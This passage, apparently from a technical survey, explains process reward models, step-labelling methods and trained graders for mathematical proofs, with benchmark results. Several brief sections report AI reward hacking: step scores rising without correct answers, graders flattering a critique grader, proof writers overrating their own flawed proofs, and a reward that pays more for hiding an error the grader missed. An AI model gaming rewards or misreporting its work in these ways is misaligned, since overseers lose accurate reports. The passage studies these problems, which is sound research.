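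In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first negative step. This saved work and kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple, since the step labels added only the location of the first mistake. Before starting, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers mixed more test questions into later work and removed labellers whose quality fell too far.

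A reward model learns little from labels on obvious mistakes, so Lightman and colleagues mostly chose convincing wrong solutions to label. These had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, which meant the model had misjudged at least one step. They did this over ten rounds, retraining the reward model after each. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions ended correctly, but 73.1% of the labelled steps were correct, because most steps in a convincing wrong solution are correct.

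The resulting model chose a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems when given 1,860 attempts at each. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts at each, it scored 72.9%, while a reward model trained on answers scored 63.8% and a majority vote scored 61.3%.

However, the two reward models had trained on different solutions. For a fairer test, the researchers trained three sets of small reward models on identical solutions. One set used their large process reward model's labels for each step, another used its labels for whole solutions, and the third used labels based only on the final answer. Step labels worked best at every dataset size. The large model's whole-solution labels worked better than final-answer labels, probably because they marked as wrong some solutions that had reached the right answer by luck.

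In the same set-up, labelling convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions chosen at random. Retraining the model that selected the solutions between rounds, as was done for PRM800K, brought no further gain in these smaller experiments.

Lightman and colleagues found that a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and that process supervision does better as the number of step labels grows. These results fit with those of Uesato and colleagues, who had few step labels and easier problems. But Lightman and colleagues judged each chosen solution by its final answer, so their tests don't directly measure how often it was well reasoned.

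### From step scores to a solution score

To choose between solutions, developers have to combine the step scores into one number. Suppose a process reward model scores the digit-cancelling solution about the pupils, and also a valid solution that it is less sure about:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the sixes | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
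| Divides 16 and 64 by 16 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The average favours the bad solution because two good steps make up for a terrible one. An argument needs every step to be correct, so the product and the minimum are better choices. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given the steps before it, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct.

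Multiplying the step scores favours short solutions. Three steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.86, and ten have a product of 0.60, while the minimum is 0.95 in both cases. The choice made little difference for Lightman and colleagues, who got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

Adding up step scores becomes more misleading as solutions get longer. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is 99% reliable. On average, 99 steps are correct, but the chance that all 100 are correct is about 37%.

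### Labels from sampled continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced human labellers with an answer key. To label a step, they give a model the solution up to and including that step and have it finish the problem several times. If $k$ of the $N$ continuations reach the right answer, the step gets one of two labels:

$$y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{k}{N}$$

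If three of eight continuations are right, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. Neither label establishes whether the step is correct.

In one case, the problem asks for the change from £20 after buying four £3 pens, and the step being labelled is "the pens cost £14". Five of the eight continuations subtract 14 from 20 and answer £6. The other three redo the multiplication, get £12, and answer £8. The step is wrong, but its hard label is "correct" because some continuations still reach the right answer.

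In the other case, the step is a correct first move in a difficult geometry problem. The model seldom finishes the solution from there, so even three successes in eight continuations would be lucky. If it succeeds one time in ten, all eight continuations fail 43% of the time, and the correct step is then labelled 0 on both scales.

Sampling more continuations makes the hard label less likely to reject a correct step but more likely to accept a wrong one. If a model recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, the hard label will mark that step correct 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% with eight. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they checked 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more.

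Digit-cancelling is an even worse problem for this method. Once the sixes are cancelled, nearly every continuation will convert 1/4 to 25%, so the bad step gets a perfect score on both scales.

The great advantage of labelling steps automatically is scale. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions without human step labels. When they used the resulting reward model to train Mistral-7B by reinforcement learning, its score on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using a reward model trained on answers. Their reward model also beat one trained on PRM800K at choosing between solutions to MATH problems. They attribute this to having four times as much data and to PRM800K's solutions, which came from GPT-4, being different from those being scored.

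### What ProcessBench measures

How well a model chooses solutions with right answers is a poor measure of whether it can find bad steps. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this directly, using 3,400 solutions by twelve models to school, competition and Olympiad problems. The model under test has to identify the earliest step with an error, or say that there is none. Later steps don't count, because a step that follows correctly from a mistake is hard to classify.

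People with doctoral-level training in mathematics supplied the answers. Three of them read each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. If no three agreed, the researchers dropped the solution. They discarded about 30% of solutions in all, so the test leaves out many cases that experts find debatable.

The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. A model that approves every solution gets 0% on the flawed ones and 100% on the correct ones, so its F1 is 0.

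The expert annotators also found errors in 3.5% of the solutions with right answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. These solutions came from 2024 models, but the trend suggests that answer keys are least informative about reasoning on the hardest problems.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used ProcessBench to compare sources of step labels. All the reward models below started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

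| Source of step labels | Solutions | Accuracy when choosing from eight attempts | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A 72-billion-parameter model reads each step | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The reward model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, despite having the least training data. It was worse at choosing solutions than the model trained on the new continuation labels, and none of the four models beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%. The two tests disagree partly because the solution-choosing test penalises a reward model for rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. On the ProcessBench cases of that kind, the model trained on human labels located the error 38.2%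 of the time, compared with 3.8% for the model trained on Math-Shepherd's data.

Some published process reward models had shifted towards judging final answers rather than individual steps. In four of the models Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions.

Their explanation is that continuations measure the chance of eventual success rather than the correctness of the current step. This also affects how to combine the scores. Each chance of success already reflects the earlier steps, so multiplying them counts the same doubt several times. For reward models trained on continuations, using the last score alone worked better than using the product or the minimum.

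### Keeping the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues propose keeping a solution only if the continuations and a model that reads the steps place the first error at the same step. In the pens example, the continuations would mark "the pens cost £14" as correct and the reading model should reject it, so the solution would be dropped. A solution to a hard problem would also be dropped if its first step is correct but no continuation solves the problem. This filter avoids many wrong labels, but it probably removes hard problems more often than easy ones.

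The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. Models trained on those solutions found errors much better than models trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as models trained on all the labels from the reading model. The filter therefore reduced the amount of training data needed, but didn't clearly improve on using the reading model alone.

Hard labels worked better than soft ones after filtering, and the best rule was to label a step wrong only if all eight continuations failed. Zhang and colleagues released reward models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, which scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench. The larger model located the error in only 58.1% of the flawed solutions that reached the right answer.

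### Learning to check steps from answers alone

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes TIPS, a method that trains a model to check reasoning steps without step labels in the training data. The model reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step of the solution, and says whether the solution is correct overall. The reward is 1 if this overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. The step labels aren't rewarded separately, but GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it reinforces them along with a correct verdict.

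One proposed solution gives 0 raised to an enormous power as 1, on the grounds that any positive integer to the power 0 is 1. A model that skims the steps may miss that this reverses the rule, but one that catches the error will reject the solution and earn the reward.

Training used only 3,200 solutions. These are the average F1 scores on ProcessBench:

| Starting model | Training | F1 |
|---|---|---|
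| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | none | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | step labels from continuations | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | TIPS | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | none | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | TIPS | 85.2 |

The best of these beat every trained process reward model in the comparison, as well as GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and Claude-4.7-Opus (79.3), neither of which had special training for the task. OpenAI's older o1-mini scored higher, at 87.9. The model trained on PRM800K scored 56.5, but it started from a weaker model and didn't write out its reasoning, so the gap is weak evidence about the value of human labels.

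Written thinking seems essential. Two earlier methods also learn step scores from answers, but without written thinking. They scored below 30 with the same 3,200 solutions and below 46 with 197,000.

Fan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much the written thoughts reveal about which steps are correct. In bits, it is

$$H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the verdict $D$ given $R$, the model's internal representation after it has read the solution but before it starts thinking. The second is the uncertainty corresponding to the model's error rate $P_e$. The third is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain even if the correctness of every step, $Y$, were known.

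Suppose the verdict starts as a coin flip (1 bit) and the trained model is wrong 5% of the time (0.29 bits). If the step labels predict the verdict 99% of the time, the last term is 0.08 and the thoughts must contain at least 0.63 bits of information about the steps. If they predict it only 75% of the time, the last term is 0.81 and the bound is below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. This fits the smaller gains on tool-use tests, where a bad step doesn't always ruin the result. Average accuracy at finding the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points.

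The bound concerns information, so it doesn't ensure that the model states the step labels correctly. Also, if the verdicts come from an answer key, the digit-cancelling solution counts as correct, and a model that rejects it because of its second step earns no reward. TIPS works best when few solutions reach the right answer by luck.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that step annotations remained particularly important for ProcessBench, where a reward model trained on pseudo-labels (stand-ins for real annotations) scored very low.

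### Step scores behind an answer check

Using a process reward model as the reward in reinforcement learning risks reward hacking. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (*VeriGate*, 2026) observed this when they rewarded a combined step score directly. The scores rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat.

Their alternative uses ordinary GRPO whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. It uses step scores only when every attempt fails and GRPO would provide no learning signal. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, every attempt failed on 41.7% of MATH problems and 79.2% of problems in a harder set.

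In those groups, each step gets credit for itself and everything after it. If step $k$ of attempt $i$ has score $r_{i,k}$ and the attempt has $S_i$ steps, the credit for step $j$ is

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

VeriGate adjusts each step's credit by subtracting the group's average credit and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a group consists of two failed attempts, one with step scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. A step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps in that attempt, so the credits are 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1 for the first attempt, and 2.1, 1.2 and 0.4 for the second. After the adjustment, the two opening steps get +0.46 and +1.76, although both scored 0.9, because the steps that followed scored higher in the second attempt.

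Average accuracy on six benchmarks improved by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every credit in a group, or multiplying all of them by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged, so a trick that shifts all the credits equally gains nothing. But adding a constant to every step score does change the advantages, because an early step's credit sums more scores than a late one's. Because credits are sums, a long attempt can also collect more credit than a short one just by having more steps.

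The process reward model is also least reliable where VeriGate uses it. Its scores matched correctness fairly closely on MATH but much less closely on harder problems, where many correct solutions got low scores. The answer check limits the effect of these errors, because the reward model's scores can never override a correct answer in a group that contains both correct and incorrect answers.

### Where an error begins

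Even careful step checkers can blame the wrong step. Take this solution to a problem in which Ann is twice as old as Ben, and in five years their ages will add up to 40:

1. Let Ben be b years old, so Ann is 2b.
2. In five years, their ages will add up to 3b + 5.
3. So 3b + 5 = 40, and b is 11⅔.
4. Ben's age must be a whole number, so the problem has no solution.

The error is in step 2, which adds five years for only one of them. But that step looks plausible at a glance, and step 3 follows from it, so a checker may not notice a problem until the odd age in step 3 or the strange conclusion in step 4.

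Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, try to trace such errors back to their source without further training. A model checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether it provides a valid basis for the next. If a step follows but doesn't provide a valid basis for the next, the model splits that part of the solution into smaller steps and checks again. It then proposes several possible sources of the error from the whole solution and compares them, partly by rewriting steps. In the Ann and Ben example, changing 5 to 10 in step 2 makes Ben 10 and Ann 20, which removes the later difficulty.

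The paper proves that checks of the first kind alone cannot always find the earliest point where two consecutive steps fail to fit together. The theorem does not guarantee that the method finds the source. Finding it still depends on the model's judgment, though the paper reports consistent improvements on medical and other reasoning tasks.

Which step counts as the first error also depends on the labelling rules. *LeanPRM* (2026), which labels prose steps by translating them into Lean, marks the first unjustified step. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. During training, the number of cases in which one LeanPRM model flagged a step before ProcessBench's first error rose from 158 to 379. The paper suggests that the difference in rules may explain this rise, but does not test it.

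Its labels can mark a correct step as wrong because of an error in the Lean translation. One solution correctly used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the translation named the library's theorem in a form that Lean didn't accept, so the step was labelled a misuse of the theorem.

### How much a final answer reveals

Theorists disagree less than their headlines suggest about whether outcome supervision can replace step labels. Their results rest on different assumptions.

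Emadi treats a solution as a chain in which each state depends only on the one before. The learner sees many complete solutions and whether each succeeded, but no step labels. Each step blurs the effect of earlier ones, so that at most a fraction $\eta$ of the signal survives it. With $n$ solutions and an initial signal of strength $\Delta^2$, the learner can judge steps up to roughly this distance from the end:

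$$\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

With 10,000 solutions, a signal strength of 0.2 and $\eta$ of 0.85, the distance is 47 steps. Ten times as many solutions increase it only to 61, because the data needed to judge a step grows exponentially with how far back it is. Repeated attempts at the same problem add less information than independent ones because their results are correlated. If the correlation is 0.25, any number of attempts gives at most as much information as four independent ones.

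The result assumes that a step's effect on the outcome is the learner's only evidence of whether the step is valid. Pretraining already gives a language model much information about which steps are valid, and TIPS uses that information. The limit therefore applies best to a learner that starts without it.

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, derives a much smaller gap. If a chain of $n$ steps is non-redundant, supervising the steps reduces the number of examples needed by a factor that grows like $n/\log n$. For 20 steps, this factor is about 6.7, using the natural logarithm and ignoring constants.

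*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) analyzes learners that see complete correct solutions to imitate. It assumes that one fixed rule produces each token from the text so far, and that a learner could master this rule after a limited number of mistakes. If the learner sees every intermediate token, the limit on mistakes doesn't depend on the solution's length. Human solutions fit this model imperfectly, since people skip steps and don't all follow the same rule.

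*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that reinforcement learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. It concludes that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. Polynomial factors can still be large. If the factor were the square of the number of steps, a 50-step solution would need 2,500 times as much data.

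Their theorem also assumes good coverage, meaning roughly that the data include enough of the behaviour the learner needs to evaluate. Emadi explains that coverage in his setting gets exponentially worse as chains get longer, so the two theorems don't conflict. Real training probably includes both good and poor coverage. A model that solves a problem on a quarter of its attempts produces plenty of good solutions to learn from, but it produces none on a problem where every attempt fails.

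Jia and colleagues also show that an optimal process reward can be based on how much each step changes the expected reward. This supports the idea behind Math-Shepherd if the goal is a high reward. But if the reward comes from an answer key, cancelling the sixes scores highly because it leads to the correct answer, even though the step is invalid.

### When step labels repay their cost

Developers who only want correct answers and have a reliable answer key should start without human step labels. Uesato and colleagues needed at most four tokens of human input per question to train on answers, compared with hundreds for a worked solution, and the final accuracy was similar. TIPS also supports starting this way, since a capable model can learn much of the checking from answers too.

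Step labels are more useful when people will rely on the reasoning, as students do, or when the answer is hard to check. Sound reasoning also makes it easier to tell which answers to trust. When Uesato and colleagues let their systems decline the 30% of questions on which the systems were least confident, the error rate fell about fivefold for the model that had imitated human solutions but only threefold for the one trained on answers.

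When human labels are limited, they should go first to a test set, because automatic labels can share the faults of the model they train. A test set alone can take a lot of expert work; ProcessBench required at least 10,200 expert readings, not counting those of discarded solutions. Any labels left for training should go to convincing mistakes, including solutions with right answers but suspicious steps. PRM800K mostly missed these solutions because it focused on wrong answers.

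A program can label the reasoning steps in formal logic. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) generates chains of symbolic reasoning, some with deliberate errors, and trains a model to judge each step given the ones before it. The labels are exact, but a model still has to transfer what it learns to ordinary prose.

A good step is harder to define outside mathematics. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends process reward models to other subjects, requires a good step to be correct, appropriate, insightful and quick to verify. A correct step that takes extensive work to check therefore counts as bad. This may suit short calculations, but it would penalise a step in a historical argument that cites an obscure archive.

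Agreement can also be very low. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a model to label the steps of systems that search for information and then answer questions. A stronger model's labels agreed well with these on final answers (kappa 0.82), but barely better than chance on intermediate reasoning (kappa 0.12). The labeller had to decide whether the reasoning provided "new useful information", which is a matter of opinion. Before paying for thousands of such labels, developers should have several people label the same few dozen solutions to check whether they agree.

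## Training a model to grade written proofs

Step labels are not enough to grade a proof, because some errors can be fixed in one line and others invalidate the whole argument. When a proof has no final answer to check and no faithful translation into Lean, developers can train a grader on experts' scores and use the grader's scores as the reward. In November 2025, Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek described this procedure in detail for their model DeepSeekMath-V2.

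### From expert scores to a grader

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, favouring olympiads and recent problems that ask for a proof. An existing DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. Its first attempts were short and full of errors, so they had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample with the three-level rubric, from 0 for a fatally flawed proof to 1 for a rigorous one.

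Shao and colleagues do not disclose how many proofs the experts scored or how many expert labels the later stages used, so readers cannot estimate the cost of this feedback from the paper.

The grader reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It writes a critique that lists any faults, then gives a score. If the expert's score is $s$ and the grader's is $s'$, the reward is

$$1 - |s' - s|$$

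The model receives a reward of 1 for matching the expert's grade, 0.5 for missing it by one level, and 0 for grading a fatally flawed proof as perfect or responding in the wrong format. The training algorithm is GRPO.

### Grading the critiques

This reward ignores what the critique says. Suppose the problem is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n, and a model writes:

1. n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1).
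2. One of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the product is divisible by 2.
3. For n = 1, 2, 3 and 4 the product is 0, 6, 24 and 60, so it is always divisible by 3.

Step 3 checks only four cases, which doesn't prove a claim about every number, so an expert gives the proof 0. A grader that gives 0 because of step 3 earns the full reward, but so does a grader that gives 0 because it mistakenly thinks the factorisation in step 1 is wrong.

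To fix this, experts rated a set of critiques, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, a critique grader, to predict the ratings. A critique gets 0 if all the faults it reports are invented, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if all are real, the wording is accurate and the score fits the faults. The proof grader's reward is now its score reward multiplied by its critique's predicted rating, so the false objection to step 1 gets no reward.

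The average critique rating on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of scoring accuracy. However, these ratings came from the critique grader, and training had rewarded the proof grader for getting high ratings from it. Some of the rise may therefore come from the proof grader learning to write critiques that the critique grader rates highly, rather than from inventing fewer errors.

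The critique grader also checks only the faults that a critique reports. A critique that reports none counts as reasonable even if the proof has obvious errors, so only the score reward discourages missing an error. When the expert's score is 0.5, a grader that wrongly approves the proof earns 0.5, but one that gives the correct score and reports a made-up fault earns 0. Approving the proof is therefore safer when a grader detects signs of a minor fault but can't find it.

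Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *AdvancedMathBench* by comparing each critique with an expert's analysis of the proof, so that missed errors count too. They trained one grader on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and critiques. Rewarding the critiques raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from 67.3% to 72.1% and hardly changed the share of correct proofs accepted. The test had only 94 proofs, but the result suggests that feedback on critiques can also improve the verdicts.

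### Rewarding honest self-assessment

Shao and colleagues next trained a writer, a model that produces proofs, starting from a copy of the grader. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the grader easily found flaws. Other models behave similarly. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions and found that the model admitted failure in only 114.

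The writer's reward therefore depends partly on its self-assessment. If the grader gives the proof a score of $s$, the writer gives it $s'$, and the critique grader rates the self-assessment $m$, the reward is

$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

These are the main cases, assuming that any faults reported in a flawed proof are real:

| Grader's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
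| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whatever the quality of the proof, the writer gets a higher reward when its self-assessment agrees with the grader. But a better proof always gets a higher reward than a worse proof that the writer assesses accurately. For example, a proof worth 0.5 with a perfect self-assessment gets less reward than a correct proof with a completely wrong self-assessment.

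The formula rewards honesty only as far as the grader can recognise it. If the writer notices a fatal error that the grader missed, reporting the error and scoring the proof 0 earns a reward of 0.76, while claiming the proof is perfect earns 1.

### Replacing expert labels with repeated grading

As the writer improves, its errors become subtler, and the grader needs new labelled proofs to keep up. Shao and colleagues first gave the human experts several model-written critiques of each proof to speed up their work. They then automated the labelling:

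1. The grader writes several independent critiques of the proof.
2. The critique grader examines each critique that reports faults several times. The critique stands if a majority of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no check of any kind turns up a genuine fault, the label is 1.
5. Any other proof goes to an expert or is thrown away.

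The method relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find. It also relies on repeated critiques. If each critique has a 10% chance of finding a given error, and the critiques are independent, the chance that 64 of them all miss it is about 0.1%.

In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give no rate of agreement.

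### Who marked the results

For the hardest competition problems, the system kept a pool of 64 proofs, graded each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Experts then marked the highest-scoring proof. For other tests, the researchers used their own grader.

| Test | Result | Marked by |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | experts |
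| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | experts |
| Putnam 2024, an American undergraduate competition | 118 of 120 points (best human score: 90) | experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 olympiad-style problems | ahead of Google's Gemini Deep Think on the easier half, not on the harder half | DeepSeek's experts |
| 91 problems at the level of China's school league | ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every subject | the model's own grader |
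| 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist | scores rose with more rounds of revision | the model's own grader |

The expert marks are good evidence that the trained writer could produce rigorous proofs. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini on the 91 problems is much weaker evidence, because DeepSeek had trained its writer to score well with the grader that marked the proofs.

### Other sources of graded proofs

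For the Open Proof Corpus, thirteen judges took four weeks to mark 5,062 proofs by six models as correct or incorrect, with a short justification for each. All the judges were former IMO contestants or finalists in their countries' IMO selection. About 10% of the proofs had two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time, since 0.95² + 0.05² is about 0.905. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions would not have prevented them.

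Dekoninck and colleagues used part of the corpus to train an 8-billion-parameter grader with GRPO. On proofs from the same source as the training proofs, its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 83.8%, compared with 89.3% for GPT-5. The gain was smaller on other data. *ProofVerifier* (2026) also reports that training improved graders of several sizes.

The corpus also includes a test of how to use a grader to choose among eight proofs of the same problem. On average, 26% of the proofs were correct. The chosen proof was correct about 36% of the time when the grader scored each proof individually, and 47% of the time when it compared proofs in pairs. Pairwise comparison may therefore be a better way to choose a proof, although the chosen proof was still wrong more than half the time.

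Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, released IMO-GradingBench, which contains 1,000 solutions that experts marked from 0 to 7. They also built an automatic grader that saw a reference solution and marking guidelines. Its average marks for 14 models correlated at 0.93 or higher with the experts' averages. But averaging over 30 problems hides grading mistakes on individual proofs, which matter because reinforcement learning rewards each proof separately. When models had to sort single solutions into four levels of quality without a reference solution, the best model was right only 54.0% of the time.

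Developers can also plant errors in a correct proof, so they know exactly what the grader should find. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 48 such proofs. Two experts agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.76. No model reached 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and without them the best reached 0.53.

They then had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in proofs and trained Qwen3.5-27B on the results. On proofs from the same generator, the model's kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.47 when it had the reference material. Without that material, kappa rose from −0.11 to 0.06, so the model's scores still agreed with the correct ones barely better than chance.

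### Letting one objection decide

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* that taking the majority verdict from several grading attempts barely improves grading. They recommend rejecting a proof if any attempt finds an error. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of finding the error in a flawed proof. With seven independent attempts, a majority will find it 13% of the time, but at least one will find it 92% of the time.

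This strictness also causes some correct proofs to be rejected. If each reading has an independent 3% chance of reporting a serious fault in a correct proof, about 19% of correct proofs will fail at least one of seven readings.

The most efficient version reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. On IMO-GradingBench, this reduced the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini accepted from about 34% to 18%, but raised the share of correct proofs it rejected from 8% to 15%. It also helped Gemini 3 Pro revise its own proofs for the 2025 IMO, raising the total mark from 13 to 22 out of 42.

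Some of the apparent mistakes were errors in the human labels. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that experts had marked correct and GPT-5 had rejected. GPT-5 had found a critical error in nine and a minor one in another nine, while its objections to the other two were nonsense. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. Rejecting a proof on a single objection therefore works best with strong graders, and tests with imperfect labels can underrate them.

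A developer can keep more correct proofs by checking the objections too. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, have one model search a proof and its parts for possible errors and another decide whether each error is real and serious. They fix the share of valid proofs that the system may reject, then measure how many invalid ones it catches. These are the results with gpt-oss-120b and a limit of 5%:

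| Method | Invalid Putnam proofs rejected | Invalid research-level proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 readings of the whole proof | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| Find possible errors, then check them | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| The same, with a trained error-checking model | 89.6% | 62.3% |

The training labels for the error-checking model required no new expert work. A model with access to the reference solution judged each proposed error five times, and an error counted as serious if at least three judgments agreed. For proofs known to be valid, every proposed error counted as false. The figures are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds using the test proofs.

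They also calculate how much reading is left for experts. If a share $p$ of the candidate proofs is valid, and the system rejects a share $r$ of invalid proofs and $f$ of valid ones, the number of proofs an expert must read for each valid one is

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-r)}{p(1-f)}$$

When only one proof in a hundred is valid, even a good grader leaves a lot of work. The research-level figures give about 68 proofs for repeated reading and 40 for the trained system.

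### How often graders accept wrong proofs

Kong and colleagues made the broadest comparison of graders from 2026, using 888 proofs at university and doctoral-exam level. Experts with doctoral-level training read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from easily fixed ones. In the table, a rejection has a sound reason if its explanation also matched the expert's analysis.

| Model | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for a sound reason |
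|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 26.7% | 21.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 was among the best at catching flawed proofs, but about a quarter of its correct rejections came with an inadequate explanation. Nearly all the correct proofs it rejected had only harmless omissions or unusual notation. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted almost every correct proof, but also most of the flawed ones.

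Kong and colleagues got better results with a specialised grader, training Intern-S2-Preview, a 35-billion-parameter model, on about 2,000 expert annotations of proofs. Most of the proofs were wrong, and training on them made the grader so strict that it rejected 43.2% of correct proofs. The researchers then had models repair about 1,200 flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, and added the repaired proofs to the training data as correct examples. This cut the share of correct proofs rejected to 18.6%.

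The finished grader read each proof eight times and rejected it if it objected in any reading. On a set of 94 proofs, it accepted 15.0% of the flawed ones and rejected 20.6% of the correct ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 20.0% and rejected 36.8%. The trained grader's lead on correct proofs came from training, but its lead on flawed proofs came from the extra readings, since it accepted 23.0% of flawed proofs before they were added.

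These rates depend heavily on the test. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 accepted only 5% of flawed proofs on IMO-GradingBench. It accepted 35.0% on Kong and colleagues' test, partly because they had selected proofs that an automatic grader judged inconsistently. A developer should therefore test a grader on proofs like those the proof writer will produce.

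Graders can also do well on research mathematics if they work through a proof carefully, although the evidence is limited. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a system that checked each step and then confirmed each suspected flaw caught all ten invalid proofs and approved eight of eleven valid ones. GPT-5.4 with simpler prompting missed the planted flaws and reported nonexistent gaps in valid proofs.

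### Errors that the writer and grader both miss

DeepSeek's writer starts as a copy of its grader, so the two may miss the same errors. If neither detects an error, the writer gets the full reward for a wrong proof. The automatic labelling then records the proof as correct, and the next grader learns to accept it. Running more critiques won't help if they have no chance of finding the error, and it helps little if the chance is small. If each critique has a 1% chance, 64 independent critiques will all miss the error 53% of the time.

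Dekoninck and colleagues found signs of shared blind spots when four models judged their own and one another's proofs. Three of the four were least accurate when judging their own proofs. OpenAI's o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with at least 84.8% of the proofs from each of the other models. The other three models judged between 79.1% and 91.6% of o3's proofs correctly, so its proofs were not unusually hard to judge.

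A grader can also miss an error that it is able to recognise. Naik and colleagues describe graders that repeat a proof's faulty reasoning and approve it, and graders that supply a missing argument without reporting the gap. One of their prompts uses this second tendency by asking the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs substantive repairs. Together, twelve prompts with different instructions led gpt-oss-120b to find 137 of 140 errors, though the researchers had refined the prompts on those same proofs.

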